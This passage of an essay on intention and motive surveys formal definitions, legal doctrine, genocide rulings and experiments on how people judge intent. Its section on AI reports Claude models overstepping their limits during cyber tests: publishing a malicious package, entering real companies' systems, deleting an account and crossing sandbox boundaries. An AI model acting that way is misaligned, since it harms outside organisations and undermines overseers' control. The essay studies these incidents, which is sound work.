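| The insurer pays | 100 | Yes |
| Both | 100 | Yes |

Bob intends to get the payment, because he would have no reason to start the fire if the insurer were going to pay anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car. The last row could suggest that he intends both, so Ward and colleagues count only the smallest sets of results that would change the agent's choice. The payment alone would change Bob's choice, so their definition excludes the car's destruction.

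These definitions have to use sets of results because people often act for several reasons. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, to look generous and to pay less tax. Each benefit is worth 4 to her and the gift costs her 5, so giving is worth 7. If she were going to get one of the benefits anyway, keeping her money would be worth 4, and she would still give. If she were going to get any two anyway, keeping her money would be worth 8, and she wouldn't give. The smallest sets that change her choice are therefore pairs, and since each benefit belongs to a pair, she intends all three. She doesn't intend to receive the charity's newsletter, which is in none of these pairs.

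A final refinement concerns luck. A spy sends signals that direct enemy submarines into minefields. Sometimes a signal fails to arrive, and the submarine picks a direction at random. If it sails into the mines anyway, the spy has got what he wanted but did not intentionally cause it. The test therefore also has to find the smallest set of circumstances in which the result matters to the choice. In full, an agent following a policy π intends the results Y in the circumstances W if, for some alternative policy π′,

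expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ when Y turns out, in W, as it would have under π

and no smaller Y or W would do. All the probabilities and causal connections are those the agent believes in.

The nephew would leave the pump alone if his relatives were about to die anyway, so he intends their deaths. The wage-earner would keep pumping even then, so he does not intend them. The test covers only direct intention, so a court would have to add a rule about foreseen side effects.

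Ward and colleagues build on *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018). Its first definition is a similar test of whether an agent intends to affect something, such as whether a patient lives. Under the second, the agent intends to bring about whichever possible outcome it considers best. A surgeon whose patient dies in a dangerous operation therefore intended to cure the patient, not to kill them.

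Ward and colleagues find a fault in the second definition, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's. A program might recommend addictive videos to keep people watching. Sometimes a user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the program its highest score, although it cannot make anyone fall asleep. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the program intends the user to fall asleep with the app running, but doesn't intend the ordinary watching that explains its choice of videos. Ward and colleagues' definition gives the opposite result in both cases.

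Both definitions depend on which alternatives we compare with the action. Suppose the nephew chooses poison over a gun because poison is less likely to get him caught. If shooting is the only alternative we consider, his relatives die either way, and both definitions imply that he intends only to avoid arrest. To count their deaths as intended, we also have to consider the alternative of leaving them alone.

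### The hard cases

Both definitions can handle cases where an agent has two reasons, each sufficient on its own. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis bombs a restaurant table because he wants both his cousin Rufus and Rufus's companion Sibella dead. He would still do it if only one of them were certain to die anyway, so if we fixed one death at a time, we would conclude that he intended neither. He loses his reason for the bombing only when both deaths are fixed, so he intends both.

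The definitions do worse when one thing an agent wants leads to another. Suppose the nephew also hates his relatives, and values their deaths at 10, the estate at 10 and the trouble of pumping at −1. If he were going to inherit anyway, he would still pump, since pumping is worth 19 and the estate alone is worth 10. If they were going to die anyway, he would inherit as well and get the full 20 without pumping. The deaths alone are enough to change his choice, so the estate drops out, as the car did. The definitions therefore imply that he intends the deaths but not the inheritance, which is absurd. Sander Beckers pointed out this problem to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner with the example of a student who studies for both good grades and a job. They fix it by adding a variable for the satisfaction that the grades bring. If we separate the nephew's satisfaction from the deaths in the same way, he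 does intend to inherit.

The choice of variables also determines how the definitions treat the closeness problem. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider someone who diverts a runaway trolley on to a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop before it reaches five others. The person intends to hit the man but not to kill him if the model has separate variables for the collision and the death, but intends to kill him if one variable covers both. They suggest using a single variable when the agent cannot imagine one event without the other, which resembles Bennett's test of what an ordinary person could conceive of. The terror bomber who needs the children only to seem dead can therefore still be classed as not intending to kill them, if he chooses the variables.

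Mistaken beliefs cause less trouble. As Louis drives to his uncle's house, he believes that his uncle is at home and that the person in the road is a stranger. He doesn't want to hit the stranger, so he doesn't intend to. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner argue that Davidson's nervous climber did not let go intentionally, because by the time his grip loosened he no longer had any alternative. That seems right, but we still have to decide when someone has lost control of his hands, which is most of what made the case difficult.

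### Tests on a game and a language model

Researchers can rarely inspect what an AI system believes, so Ward and colleagues also give a version of their test that uses only behaviour. An observer guarantees a result and checks whether the system then acts differently. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test agrees with their main definition if the system does what is best in every environment and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

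They first apply it to earlier experiments with *CoinRun*, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. One program had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin in front of this program, it still ran to the right-hand end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another program, which had trained with coins in many places, no longer ran to the end once the coin was in front of it, so by the behavioural test it had intended to get the coin.

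Ward and colleagues then tested the language model GPT-4. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to get help. They also instructed GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana". It kept hinting when the user said "apple" and stopped once the user said "banana".

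In one test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Taken at face value, this implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have connected the French text with explosives until the user named one, or that the new sentence may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. On either explanation, the sentence was meant only to establish that the user already had the knowledge, but it also changed how GPT-4 assessed the request. This kind of side effect is hard to avoid with language models, because the observer usually holds an outcome fixed by telling the model about it.

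### Models that were told they had no internet access

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes four cases in which a model broke into real organisations' systems during a test. Each model had to find a secret piece of data, called a flag, in a fictional company's network. Each was told that it had no internet access, but not which systems it was allowed to attack. A configuration mistake had left the internet connection open.

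Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site that most Python software comes from, to get its target to install it. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and Mythos 5 used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database. It had repeatedly written that the internet around it was simulated. At one point it wrote that a website "smells like the REAL internet" and that uploading to the real PyPI would be wrong, but then concluded that this was probably a simulation.

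The definitions give different answers about what it intended, and some of the answers depend on what it believed.

| Result | Ward and colleagues | Ashton |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the flag | Intended | Directly intended |
| Publishing the package | Intended as a means | Directly intended as a means |
| Harm to outside companies, if it thought this very unlikely | Not intended | Reckless, if it knowingly took an unreasonable risk |
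| Harm to outside companies, if it thought this almost certain | Not intended | Obliquely intended |

On Ward and colleagues' definition, it makes no difference to the last two rows whether Mythos 5 thought the companies were real. Harming them did nothing to help it find the flag, so the harm was a side effect either way. Ashton's oblique intention does depend on the belief. (Ashton's implicit aim, taken literally, would make the harm directly intended if Mythos 5 foresaw it at all.)

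It is hard to say what Mythos 5 believed. In July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic reported three of the incidents and said that the models seemed to have mistaken real targets for part of the simulation. By September, Anthropic thought it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote. When its researchers showed each piece of evidence separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems, though Mythos 5 had clearly made that judgment only about 1% of the time during the incident.

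The researchers also replayed the moment before Mythos 5 committed to the upload, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about as often, roughly 45% of the time. Only a flat statement that it was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route.

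Anthropic calls this behaviour reckless, meaning that the model kept pursuing its task even when this could cause harm. In law, recklessness usually requires the person to be aware of the risk. When the researchers paused one replay and asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was real, it answered 5%, then 2% or less when questioned further. Even 5% could be an unreasonable risk when the possible harm is a break-in at a stranger's company. But a definition that relies on the agent's own beliefs favours an agent that tends to believe whatever suits its goal. Ashton anticipates this, and notes that courts sometimes treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware that its reasoning was misleading, so it is unclear whether that rule would apply.

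Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded users' records and deleted an account. When researchers paused the run at various points to question it, 89% of the time it said that the company was real, and 75% of the time it said that it had permission. If those answers are accurate, it intended to enter a real company's system but did not intend to enter without permission. It almost never considered whether it had permission, which is closer to what lawyers call negligence, the failure to notice a risk that one should have noticed. A notice on the site forbidding access cut the rate at which it acted against the company from about 69% to 23%, and a firmer message from the operator cut the rate to zero.

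### Persistence and states of mind

Goal-directedness is how persistently an agent works towards a goal, whatever the goal is, so an agent can be strongly goal-directed without intending harm. One way to measure goal-directedness is to give a model a task it can't finish within its limits and see whether it goes beyond them. In 2026, Anthropic built simulated hacking exercises of this kind. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively. In coding tasks that a model could not complete without testing or breaking the boundary of its computing environment, Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

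These figures probably overstate how often the models would do such things in ordinary use, because another AI system was actively trying to provoke them. Whenever Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful in the hacking exercise, it had also written, correctly this time, that its surroundings were simulated. But models have harmed real systems even without a configuration mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unapproved actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately left internet access on.

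A model's persistence doesn't show which goal it is pursuing. In one of the four incidents in Anthropic's September report, an unreleased model went on to attack neighbouring systems after its target shut down. Anthropic replayed the incident from the point where the model discovered the shutdown, but told it in advance that it could end a broken task without penalty. The model gave up within four turns every time. In Ward and colleagues' terms, it may have intended to bring the task to an acceptable end, and treated capturing the flag as one way to do so.

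Persistence can also mislead the behavioural test. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 to attack only the systems named in its task, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since. A system that persists in this way might carry on after someone had secured the result it was working for, and an observer using the test would conclude that it had never intended that result. Ward and colleagues' proof excludes such systems by assuming that the agent always does what is best. An observer who doubts that assumption still has the problem of inferring goals from behaviour alone.

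A more basic objection is that passing the test doesn't show that a system has a state of mind. A thermostat passes, because it leaves the boiler off if the room is going to be warm anyway. By the test, then, it intends to warm the room when it turns the boiler on. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say it suits a system better the more the system resembles a rational agent. Dennett would probably be content with that, since he thinks a thermostat and a person differ only in degree. Someone who thinks, as Bratman does, that intending requires being settled on something will want evidence about what happens inside the system.

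Ashton expects such evidence to be easier to get from programs than from people, because a court can examine how a program works internally. For language models, the methods for getting it are still crude. Anthropic studied Mythos 5 with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. The model had explicitly called its surroundings simulated at 234 points, and at 44 of these the tool's output indicated that the surroundings were real. The tool sometimes invents things, and Anthropic treats the result as only weak evidence that the model had doubts it didn't express.

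## Motive and its place in law

The definitions of intention written for machines start from the value an agent gives to each outcome and leave out why the agent values it. The nephew at the pump may want his relatives' estate out of greed, out of fear of his creditors, or to pay for his daughter's operation, and in each case he intends the same deaths. Detectives, juries and newspapers care a great deal about his motive, but under a long-standing doctrine of criminal law it has no bearing on guilt.

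Motive is also harder to define than it looks. Güver compares two ordinary statements, that a woman killed her son out of compassion and that a man entered a building to steal. Both give a motive, but compassion is an emotion that seems to have pushed the woman to act, while stealing is the man's aim.

### Revenge, friendship and gain

Anscombe divides motives into backward-looking ones such as revenge, interpretative ones such as friendship, and forward-looking ones. This division accounts for some of this variety. Stealing is forward-looking, so someone who gives it as the man's motive is stating the intention with which he went in.

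Anscombe thinks revenge involves more than an injury causing retaliation. As Speaks explains, a past event can answer the question "Why?" in Anscombe's sense only if its relevance depends on the agent's thinking it good or bad. If the man at the pump is avenging his father's murder, and someone proves to him that his father died of a heart attack, he can no longer give the murder as his reason. He can only say that he thought his father had been murdered. By contrast, if a woman shrieks at a face in the window, the face still explains the shriek even if it turns out to be a friend's. Güver follows Anscombe in denying that fear was her motive for shrieking, though it would be her motive if she then ran out of the back door to escape.

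Anscombe holds that a motive helps us interpret an action but does not determine it, though as Speaks points out, she leaves "interpret" largely unexplained. Gilbert Ryle had offered a fuller account in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), arguing that motives are dispositions. When a stone breaks a window, the glass breaks because the stone hits it and also because it is brittle. Similarly, a man passes the salt because his neighbour wants it, and his politeness is a disposition like the brittleness of the glass. For Ryle, to say that someone boasted from vanity is to say that he tends to do whatever he thinks will win admiration, and that this boast was an instance of that tendency.

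Anscombe objected that if motives were dispositions, nobody could boast from vanity unless he behaved vainly always or very often. That seems false, and most people who kill for money have never done so before. A defender of Ryle could reply that a disposition may stay hidden until the temptation is large enough, as a window can be brittle for years before a stone hits it. But then we may learn little about the killer's motive from his past conduct.

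### What makes a motive bad

Jeremy Bentham, who gave lawyers the idea of oblique intention, thought motives were a poor guide to blame. He describes a boy who reads an improving book, spins a top, and sets a mad ox loose in a crowd. The boy may have acted from curiosity all three times, though people would probably call his motive for releasing the ox abominable. Ordinary words for motives obscure this because they also express approval or disapproval. We call the desire for money "avarice" when we dislike what it leads to and "industry" when we approve.

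Bentham concluded that no kind of motive is bad in itself, since every motive is ultimately a desire to gain some pleasure or avoid some pain. He applied this even to malice, arguing that the pleasure a man takes in his enemy's suffering is good in itself, however terrible the things he does to obtain it.

Later in the nineteenth century, the philosopher Henry Sidgwick pointed out that people can judge a motive either in isolation or together with the motives that accompany it or ought to. Nobody objects to a statesman's wanting money, but many people would object if he wanted nothing else from public life. Plenty of harmless heirs share the nephew's wish for the estate, but unlike him, they also care enough about their relatives not to kill them. Sidgwick thought that people confuse motive with intention because they make a related shift, sometimes judging a single act and sometimes the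 whole series it belongs to. The nephew's trip to buy poison may look innocent on its own but not as part of his plan.

### Two legal theories and the Inglis case

Güver finds two theories of motive among legal writers. On the separation thesis, motives differ in kind from intentions. A motive is an emotion or character trait that causes an intention, which is conscious and chosen. The motive explains why the person acted, and the intention determines what the person did. On the connection thesis, a motive is a further intention. The jurist John Salmond distinguished a person's immediate intent, which concerns the criminal act itself, from the "ulterior intent" for the sake of which the person commits it.

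The English case of *R v Inglis* (2010) illustrates the difference between intention and motive. A young man fell out of an ambulance on the way to hospital, suffered severe head injuries and went into a coma. The first prognosis was hopeful, but his mother, Frances Inglis, believed that he was suffering and injected him with a lethal dose of heroin. The Court of Appeal upheld her murder conviction. She had intended to kill him, and her motive of sparing him pain did not change that.

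According to the separation thesis, compassion caused Inglis to form the intention to kill her son. According to the connection thesis, she killed him with the further intention of ending his suffering. She is guilty either way. But each thesis fits only one of the two statements Güver begins with, because compassion does not look like an intention, and stealing is neither an emotion nor a character trait. Many writers conclude that "motive" is ambiguous, and that criminal law takes account of only some of the ends people want.

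### Focal desires

Güver thinks desire can unite the two senses, because a desire both causes action and has an aim. Killing someone out of compassion means killing from a desire to end that person's suffering. The burglar's aim may also come from an emotion. If he wants to pile up possessions, he acts from greed, and if he believes the owner took the goods from him unjustly, he may think he is acting from righteousness.

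Not every desire is a motive. A woman queuing for ice cream wants to get her wallet out, but only as a means of buying the ice cream. On a popular view, her motive is whatever she wants for its own sake. Güver objects that hardly anyone wants ice cream for its own sake. People want it to cool down or to enjoy themselves, and if we keep asking why they want those things, the popular view makes happiness everyone's motive for nearly everything. But if an athlete trains to win an Olympic medal, winning it is her motive even if she wants the medal to make her parents proud.

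Güver therefore identifies a motive with a focal desire, the outermost desire that is actually guiding the action and whose satisfaction completes it. A motive can change partway through an action. If the woman in the queue can't find her wallet and panics, her motive for searching her bag becomes finding the wallet, even if she later goes back to buying ice cream.

It is not always clear where an action ends. The nephew's action could end with the deaths, the reading of the will, or a cheque to his creditors. Güver takes a conscious motive to be the furthest desire that the agent believed he was acting on. The nephew's motive then depends on how far ahead he was looking as he pumped, which could vary over the morning.

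Sidgwick thought that complexity of motive was "the rule rather than the exception", and Güver's theory allows for it. A nephew who also hates his relatives has two focal desires, one for their deaths and one for the estate. Güver adds that nobody can act on indefinitely many conscious motives at once, because each requires the agent to find suitable means and track progress. The theory does not determine how much each motive contributed, though people often want to know this. Asking whether the nephew would still have killed without one of them does not help if either alone was enough, as with Louis and the restaurant bomb.

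Unconscious motives cause more trouble. A woman might report a colleague to the tax office out of envy while sincerely believing that she is acting for the public good. Speaks uses this kind of self-deception to argue against Anscombe, who ties intentional action to the agent's knowing why she acts. Güver can accommodate the case because he identifies an unconscious motive as the desire that a fully reflective agent would naturally mention if asked. But it is hard to say what full reflection would reveal to the woman unless we already know that envy was guiding her.

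The legal scholar Walter Wheeler Cook claimed in 1916 that a psychopath may intend to kill without having a motive. Güver finds this hard to make sense of, since the killer would have to say truthfully that he had no further desire. If such a person exists, Güver would compare him to someone doodling, who controls what he does but has no purpose in doing it. The man who pumps poison out of hatred does want the deaths, but he has no aim beyond them. On the connection thesis he therefore seems to have no motive, although anyone would say that he killed from hatred. On Güver's theory, his desire for the deaths is his motive, which is a point in the theory's favour.

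Cook's other example is the wife of a rich, disabled man, who might have a motive to kill him without ever intending to. Güver thinks his theory explains this easily, because a desire does not commit anyone to acting. But a focal desire is supposed to guide an action, and the wife is not acting. Detectives who say she has a motive mean that she would gain from his death. Güver's definition is a better fit for the motives people act on than for those detectives list before they know who did it.

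### Whether motive is irrelevant to guilt

Jerome Hall wrote in his treatise that hardly any part of criminal law was "more definitely settled than that motive is irrelevant". Glanville Williams agreed that a person can commit a crime "from the best of motives", and Alan Norrie, a critic of the doctrine, accepts that it is firmly established. The doctrine concerns liability, meaning whether a person is guilty of an offence, and judges can still consider motive when they pass sentence.

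The doctrine has practical reasons behind it. Motives are often mixed and hard to prove. Assassins also usually believe their motives are good, as Anscombe's original pumper does when he poisons tyrants to bring about a better government. Inglis was sure that death was in her son's interest, but doctors had not given up on him. A rule against killing, whatever the motive, protects patients from relatives who are sincere but wrong.

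Douglas Husak objects that the doctrine conflicts with ordinary moral judgement. Most people see a great difference between killing a son to end his pain and killing him for his money. Norrie objects on historical grounds, arguing that separating motive from intention let lawyers convict a hungry man of theft without considering why he was hungry, which kept arguments about poverty and social justice out of court.

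Güver instead argues from the nature of motive that if intention is relevant to liability, motive must be too. He rejects the claim that intention describes what someone did and motive explains why. "I avenged my brother" describes what someone did by giving his motive, and "in order to restore the honour of our family" explains why he did it by giving an intention. An agent's motive and ultimate intention also usually have the same content.

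This defeats one argument for the doctrine, but not the practical ones. A legislature may decide to consider only a person's immediate purposes, even if no psychological boundary separates them from more distant ones. A voting age is a similar cutoff, since nobody's judgement changes overnight on a birthday. Husak thinks only arguments about what the law should do can settle the matter, and he seems to be right about this.

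The doctrine is also less informative than it sounds. In English law, a trespasser who enters a building intending to steal is a burglar, even if he finds nothing worth taking, but one who enters only to get out of the rain is not. So the aim that Güver's example presents as the man's motive determines whether he has committed burglary. A defender can reply that a purpose counts as intention if the offence's definition includes it, but then "motive" means only the purposes that the definition leaves out, and the doctrine is true by definition.

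### Defences, sentences and hate crimes

Emotions are a better test of the doctrine, because hatred and compassion are hard to reclassify as intentions. English law has a partial defence that reduces murder to manslaughter for people who kill after losing their self-control, for example because they had a justifiable sense that someone had seriously wronged them. The defence is not available to anyone who acted in "a considered desire for revenge". A jury may therefore have to decide whether a killer had one of Anscombe's backward-looking motives before it can decide whether the killing was murder.

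Motive has its largest official role in sentencing. Murder in England carries a mandatory life sentence, and the judge sets the minimum time in prison. The Court of Appeal reduced Inglis's minimum from nine years to five, and statute lists a belief that the killing was an act of mercy as a mitigating factor. For an adult who murders one person, the usual starting point is fifteen years, but it is thirty if he killed for gain, including an expected inheritance. The law can therefore treat an heir who poisons a rich aunt for her money more severely than a man who poisons a neighbour out of personal hatred.

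In England, hate-crime laws make motive relevant to liability as well as punishment. Under the Crime and Disorder Act 1998, an assault becomes a separate and more serious offence if it is motivated "wholly or partly" by hostility towards a racial or religious group. Because partial motivation is enough, the jury doesn't have to weigh mixed motives against each other. The prosecution can also succeed without proving motive if it shows that the attacker displayed such hostility at the time, for example by shouting a racial insult during a fight over a taxi.

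Some American statutes take into account why an attacker chose the victim. In *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), Mitchell, a young Black man, had urged a group to attack a white boy, whom they beat badly. Wisconsin law raised the maximum sentence for anyone who selected a victim because of race, and Mitchell argued that this punished him for his beliefs. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument. Judges had long considered motive in sentencing, and laws against discrimination already depended on motive. An employer, for example, may dismiss a worker for many reasons but not because of race.

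The two approaches can give different results. A mugger might rob only gay men because he expects them not to go to the police. He feels no hostility towards them and wants only their money, so he is not malicious in the narrow sense. A law about selection could cover him even though one about hostility would not.

The Supreme Court returned to the subject in *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000), which involved a man who had fired shots into the home of a Black family. A judge, not a jury, had found that he acted with the purpose of intimidating them because of their race, and this raised his maximum sentence from ten years to twenty. New Jersey argued partly that this purpose was a motive, and so a matter for sentencing. The Court held that a jury must decide any fact that raises the maximum, apart from a previous conviction, whatever the state calls it.

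The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd objects to hate-crime laws because people do not choose their hatreds, so these laws punish bad character. But people can choose whether to act from an emotion, so an attacker who can't help hating a group can still leave its members alone. In a story Anscombe mentions, for example, Plato tells a slave that he would beat him if he were not angry.

### The intent to destroy a group

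Under the Genocide Convention of 1948, killing members of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group is genocide only if the killer intends to destroy the group, in whole or in part, "as such". Lawyers call this special intent, because it goes beyond the intention to kill particular people. In Salmond's terms it is an ulterior intent, and so a motive, but courts distinguish it from motive. In *Prosecutor v. Jelisić* (2001), the appeals judges of the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal held that a person who acts for money, political advantage or power can still have the special intent. An official who helps to exterminate a minority so that he can take its land can therefore be guilty of genocide, even though he intends its destruction as a means and not, like a fanatic, as an end.

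The words "as such" still bring in something close to motive. The states negotiating the convention disagreed about whether to list the reasons a killer must have for acting, and adopted these words as a compromise. The phrase requires the killer to target people because they belong to the group, much as Wisconsin's statute does.

States rarely announce that they mean to destroy a group, so judges have to infer it from conduct. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, requires "fully conclusive" evidence. Without proof of a general plan, it infers intent only if no other inference is reasonable. Martin's *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)* (2026) recounts that Bosnia's case met this standard only for the massacre at Srebrenica, and Croatia's did not meet it at all. The standard is much stricter than the one the security manager used for the intruder in the archive.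 The manager could act on a 69% likelihood of sabotage, but the Court would have to rule out theft. Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026), published six months before the Court's latest ruling, describes this approach as designed to make findings of genocide rare.

That ruling, the International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), came on 19 November 2026 and concerned military operations in 2017 against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, the Court accepted an estimate that at least 10,000 people died, and found that more than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh. By nine votes to six, it held that Myanmar had committed genocide. Justice in Conflict's *What the ICJ’s ruling means for our understanding of genocide* (2026) notes that this was the first time the Court had found that a state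 committed genocide.

Myanmar said it had been fighting an armed group that attacked police and army posts. In a hearing reported in The New York Times' *Myanmar* (2026), Philippe Sands, a lawyer for The Gambia, replied that Myanmar "merely asserts that the motive of its operations was counterterrorism". He argued that the campaign's scale and systematic nature went far beyond any military goal. The International Court of Justice considered evidence about intent, including hate speech, the selective targeting of Rohingya villages, sexual violence, attacks on children, and the resettlement of other communities on the land. It accepted that the armed group had carried out attacks, but found many features of the operations "inconsistent with an intent to carry out counter-insurgency operations", as *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* reports.

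The judges also clarified that, under their test, genocidal intent need not be a state's only intent. Marko Milanovic, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026), calls this the most important clarification. An army can fight insurgents and try to destroy a group at the same time. Showing that the army had another aim does not defeat the inference of genocidal intent unless that aim reasonably explains the army's conduct without any intent to destroy the group.

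The six dissenting judges had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had seriously violated human rights, but they thought that forced displacement and collective punishment were other reasonable explanations for the forces' conduct. Soldiers who kill some villagers so that the rest will flee intend those deaths as a means of emptying the land. They need not intend to destroy the group, though much of what they do, such as burning houses, would look the same if they did. The dissenters accused the majority of keeping the strict test in name while undermining it in practice. Milanovic, writing for EJIL: Talk!, thinks this description is partly accurate, since the Court assessed the evidence more flexibly than in the past, but he considers the majority's approach legitimate on the whole. Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, argue that the new approach makes it hard to tell genocide from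 ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity.

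## How people judge the intentions and motives of wrongdoers

Unlike the judges who found that Myanmar had committed genocide, people who read about a crime in a newspaper don't have to explain in writing why they inferred intent, and they usually know much less about what happened. Psychologists and philosophers have run many experiments on how such people decide what a wrongdoer intended and wanted. One of the best-known results is that people's moral views seem to affect whether they call a side effect intentional.

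### The chairman and the environment

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, asked 78 people in a Manhattan park to read a short story. The vice-president of a company tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and the environment suffers. About half the participants read a version with "help" in place of "harm".

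Of the people who read about harm, 82% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23% of those who read about help said that he helped it intentionally, although he expresses the same indifference in both versions. Knobe found a similar pattern with 42 other people and a story about a lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill. When the lieutenant's order put his soldiers in the line of fire, 77% said he put them there intentionally, but when it took them out of the line of fire, only 30% said he did that intentionally. Across both experiments, people rated the blame deserved at an average of 4.8 out of 6 and the praise deserved at 1.4.

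By Anscombe's criteria, the chairman does not harm the environment intentionally, just as the wage-earner at the pump does not poison the family intentionally. Most people in the park, however, judged that the chairman did harm the environment intentionally.

This result has held up when other researchers repeated the experiment, unlike many famous results in psychology. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists two repeats, both successful. The larger was part of Many Labs 2 (2018), in which laboratories around the world repeated 28 studies and confirmed only about half of them. Nearly 8,000 people rated how far they agreed that the chairman had acted intentionally, on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages were 5.34 for harm and 2.17 for help. The effect size, d, is the difference between the two averages divided by the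 typical spread of individual answers, and psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large. Here d was 1.75, up from 1.45 in the park.

Park visitors and university students may not be typical of other people, so Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, put the story to 2,295 people from a random sample of the German population. This time 90.5% said that the chairman intentionally harmed the environment and 7.5% that he intentionally helped it. The effect was weaker among first-generation immigrants than among other Germans, and stronger among managers. The statistical model predicted the smallest gap, 71% against 43%, for religious immigrant men with young children, and the largest, 97% against 1%, for non-religious native women in management. The researchers explored many characteristics at once and did not correct for that, so some of these group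 differences may be due to chance.

At least one study has clearly failed to replicate the Knobe effect. In *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, Rasouli Manesh tested sixteen new stories on 416 Iranian students. Only 26 students read each story, but a difference as large as the one found in the park would almost certainly have shown up in groups of that size. The failure could be due to the new stories, the Persian word for "intentionally" or the students.

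### Why the harm seems intentional

In Knobe's explanation, moral judgement is part of how people decide whether something is intentional. They place an agent's attitude on a scale from strongly against a result to strongly for it, and compare it with the attitude they expect by default. They expect anyone to be at least slightly against harming the environment and slightly for helping it. A chairman who doesn't care is therefore more favourable to the harm than he should be, and less favourable to the help.

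The psychologist Mark Alicke thinks that blame distorts the judgement instead. People react badly to what the chairman did, blame him, and then justify the blame by exaggerating his intention. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman suggest that people are mainly trying to communicate, and avoid saying that the chairman "didn't do it intentionally" because it sounds like an excuse. Knobe takes the experiments to show what "intentionally" means, but if either of these explanations is right, they show how people misuse or stretch the word.

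Other explanations are based on norms, which need not be moral. Richard Holton argues that a person breaks a norm intentionally if he knowingly breaks it, but follows a norm intentionally only if it guides what he does. The chairman would have started the programme whatever its effect on the environment, so no norm guided him. Kevin Uttich and Tania Lombrozo argue that breaking a norm reveals more about someone's mind than following it does, because almost anyone might do what is expected, but a person who does something unexpected probably has a reason.

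The philosopher Philip Pettit starts from the claim that doing good requires more than doing evil. In his sense, doing good to someone requires being ready to provide the benefit even if it were less convenient, and the chairman has no such readiness. Doing evil requires nothing comparable, so he can harm the environment simply by failing to hold back.

Machery (2008), in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, thinks that people regard the harm as a downside that the chairman accepts in return for profit. The help has no downside for him, so there is nothing to accept. In one of Machery's examples, a customer wants the largest drink in the shop and pays an extra dollar for it. People say that he paid the extra dollar intentionally, though parting with it was not his goal. Nobody blames him for paying, which is a problem for Alicke's explanation of such judgments in terms of blame. But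 paying looks more like a means than a side effect, because it is how the customer gets the drink. The chairman's profit does not depend on the harm.

In *What is the cognitive basis of the side-effect effect?*, Proft, Dieball and Rakoczy (2019) compared four of these theories by varying the norm. Their stories are about Snoj, who lives on the planet Zeik and wants his tree to grow as high as possible. A shopkeeper warns him that a fertiliser will also affect the flowers around the tree. Snoj says he doesn't care and uses it. In one pair of stories, the fertiliser either kills a neighbour's flowers or makes more of them grow. In the other pairs, it produces either blue or yellow flowers, and the reason yellow is normal on Zeik varies between pairs. The 320 participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Snoj had caused the side effect intentionally.

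| What is normal on Zeik | Rating when the side effect goes against it | Rating when the side effect fits it |
|---|---|---|
| Not killing a neighbour's flowers | 4.88 | 3.45 |
| A rule allows only yellow flowers | 4.23 | 3.23 |
| Everyone chooses to grow yellow flowers | 4.60 | 3.50 |
| All flowers happen to be yellow | 3.15 | 3.45 |

The effect appeared in the first three rows but not in the last, so it does not require morality, and an unusual result alone is not enough to produce it. However, the differences between rows narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. In further studies, Proft and colleagues measured the factors that the competing theories use to explain the effect: whether the norm tells people what to do, how unexpected the result is, how much blame people assign, and what attitude they expect by default. The default attitude best matched the pattern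 of intention judgements. When the researchers changed that attitude directly, judgements of intention changed as Knobe's theory predicts.

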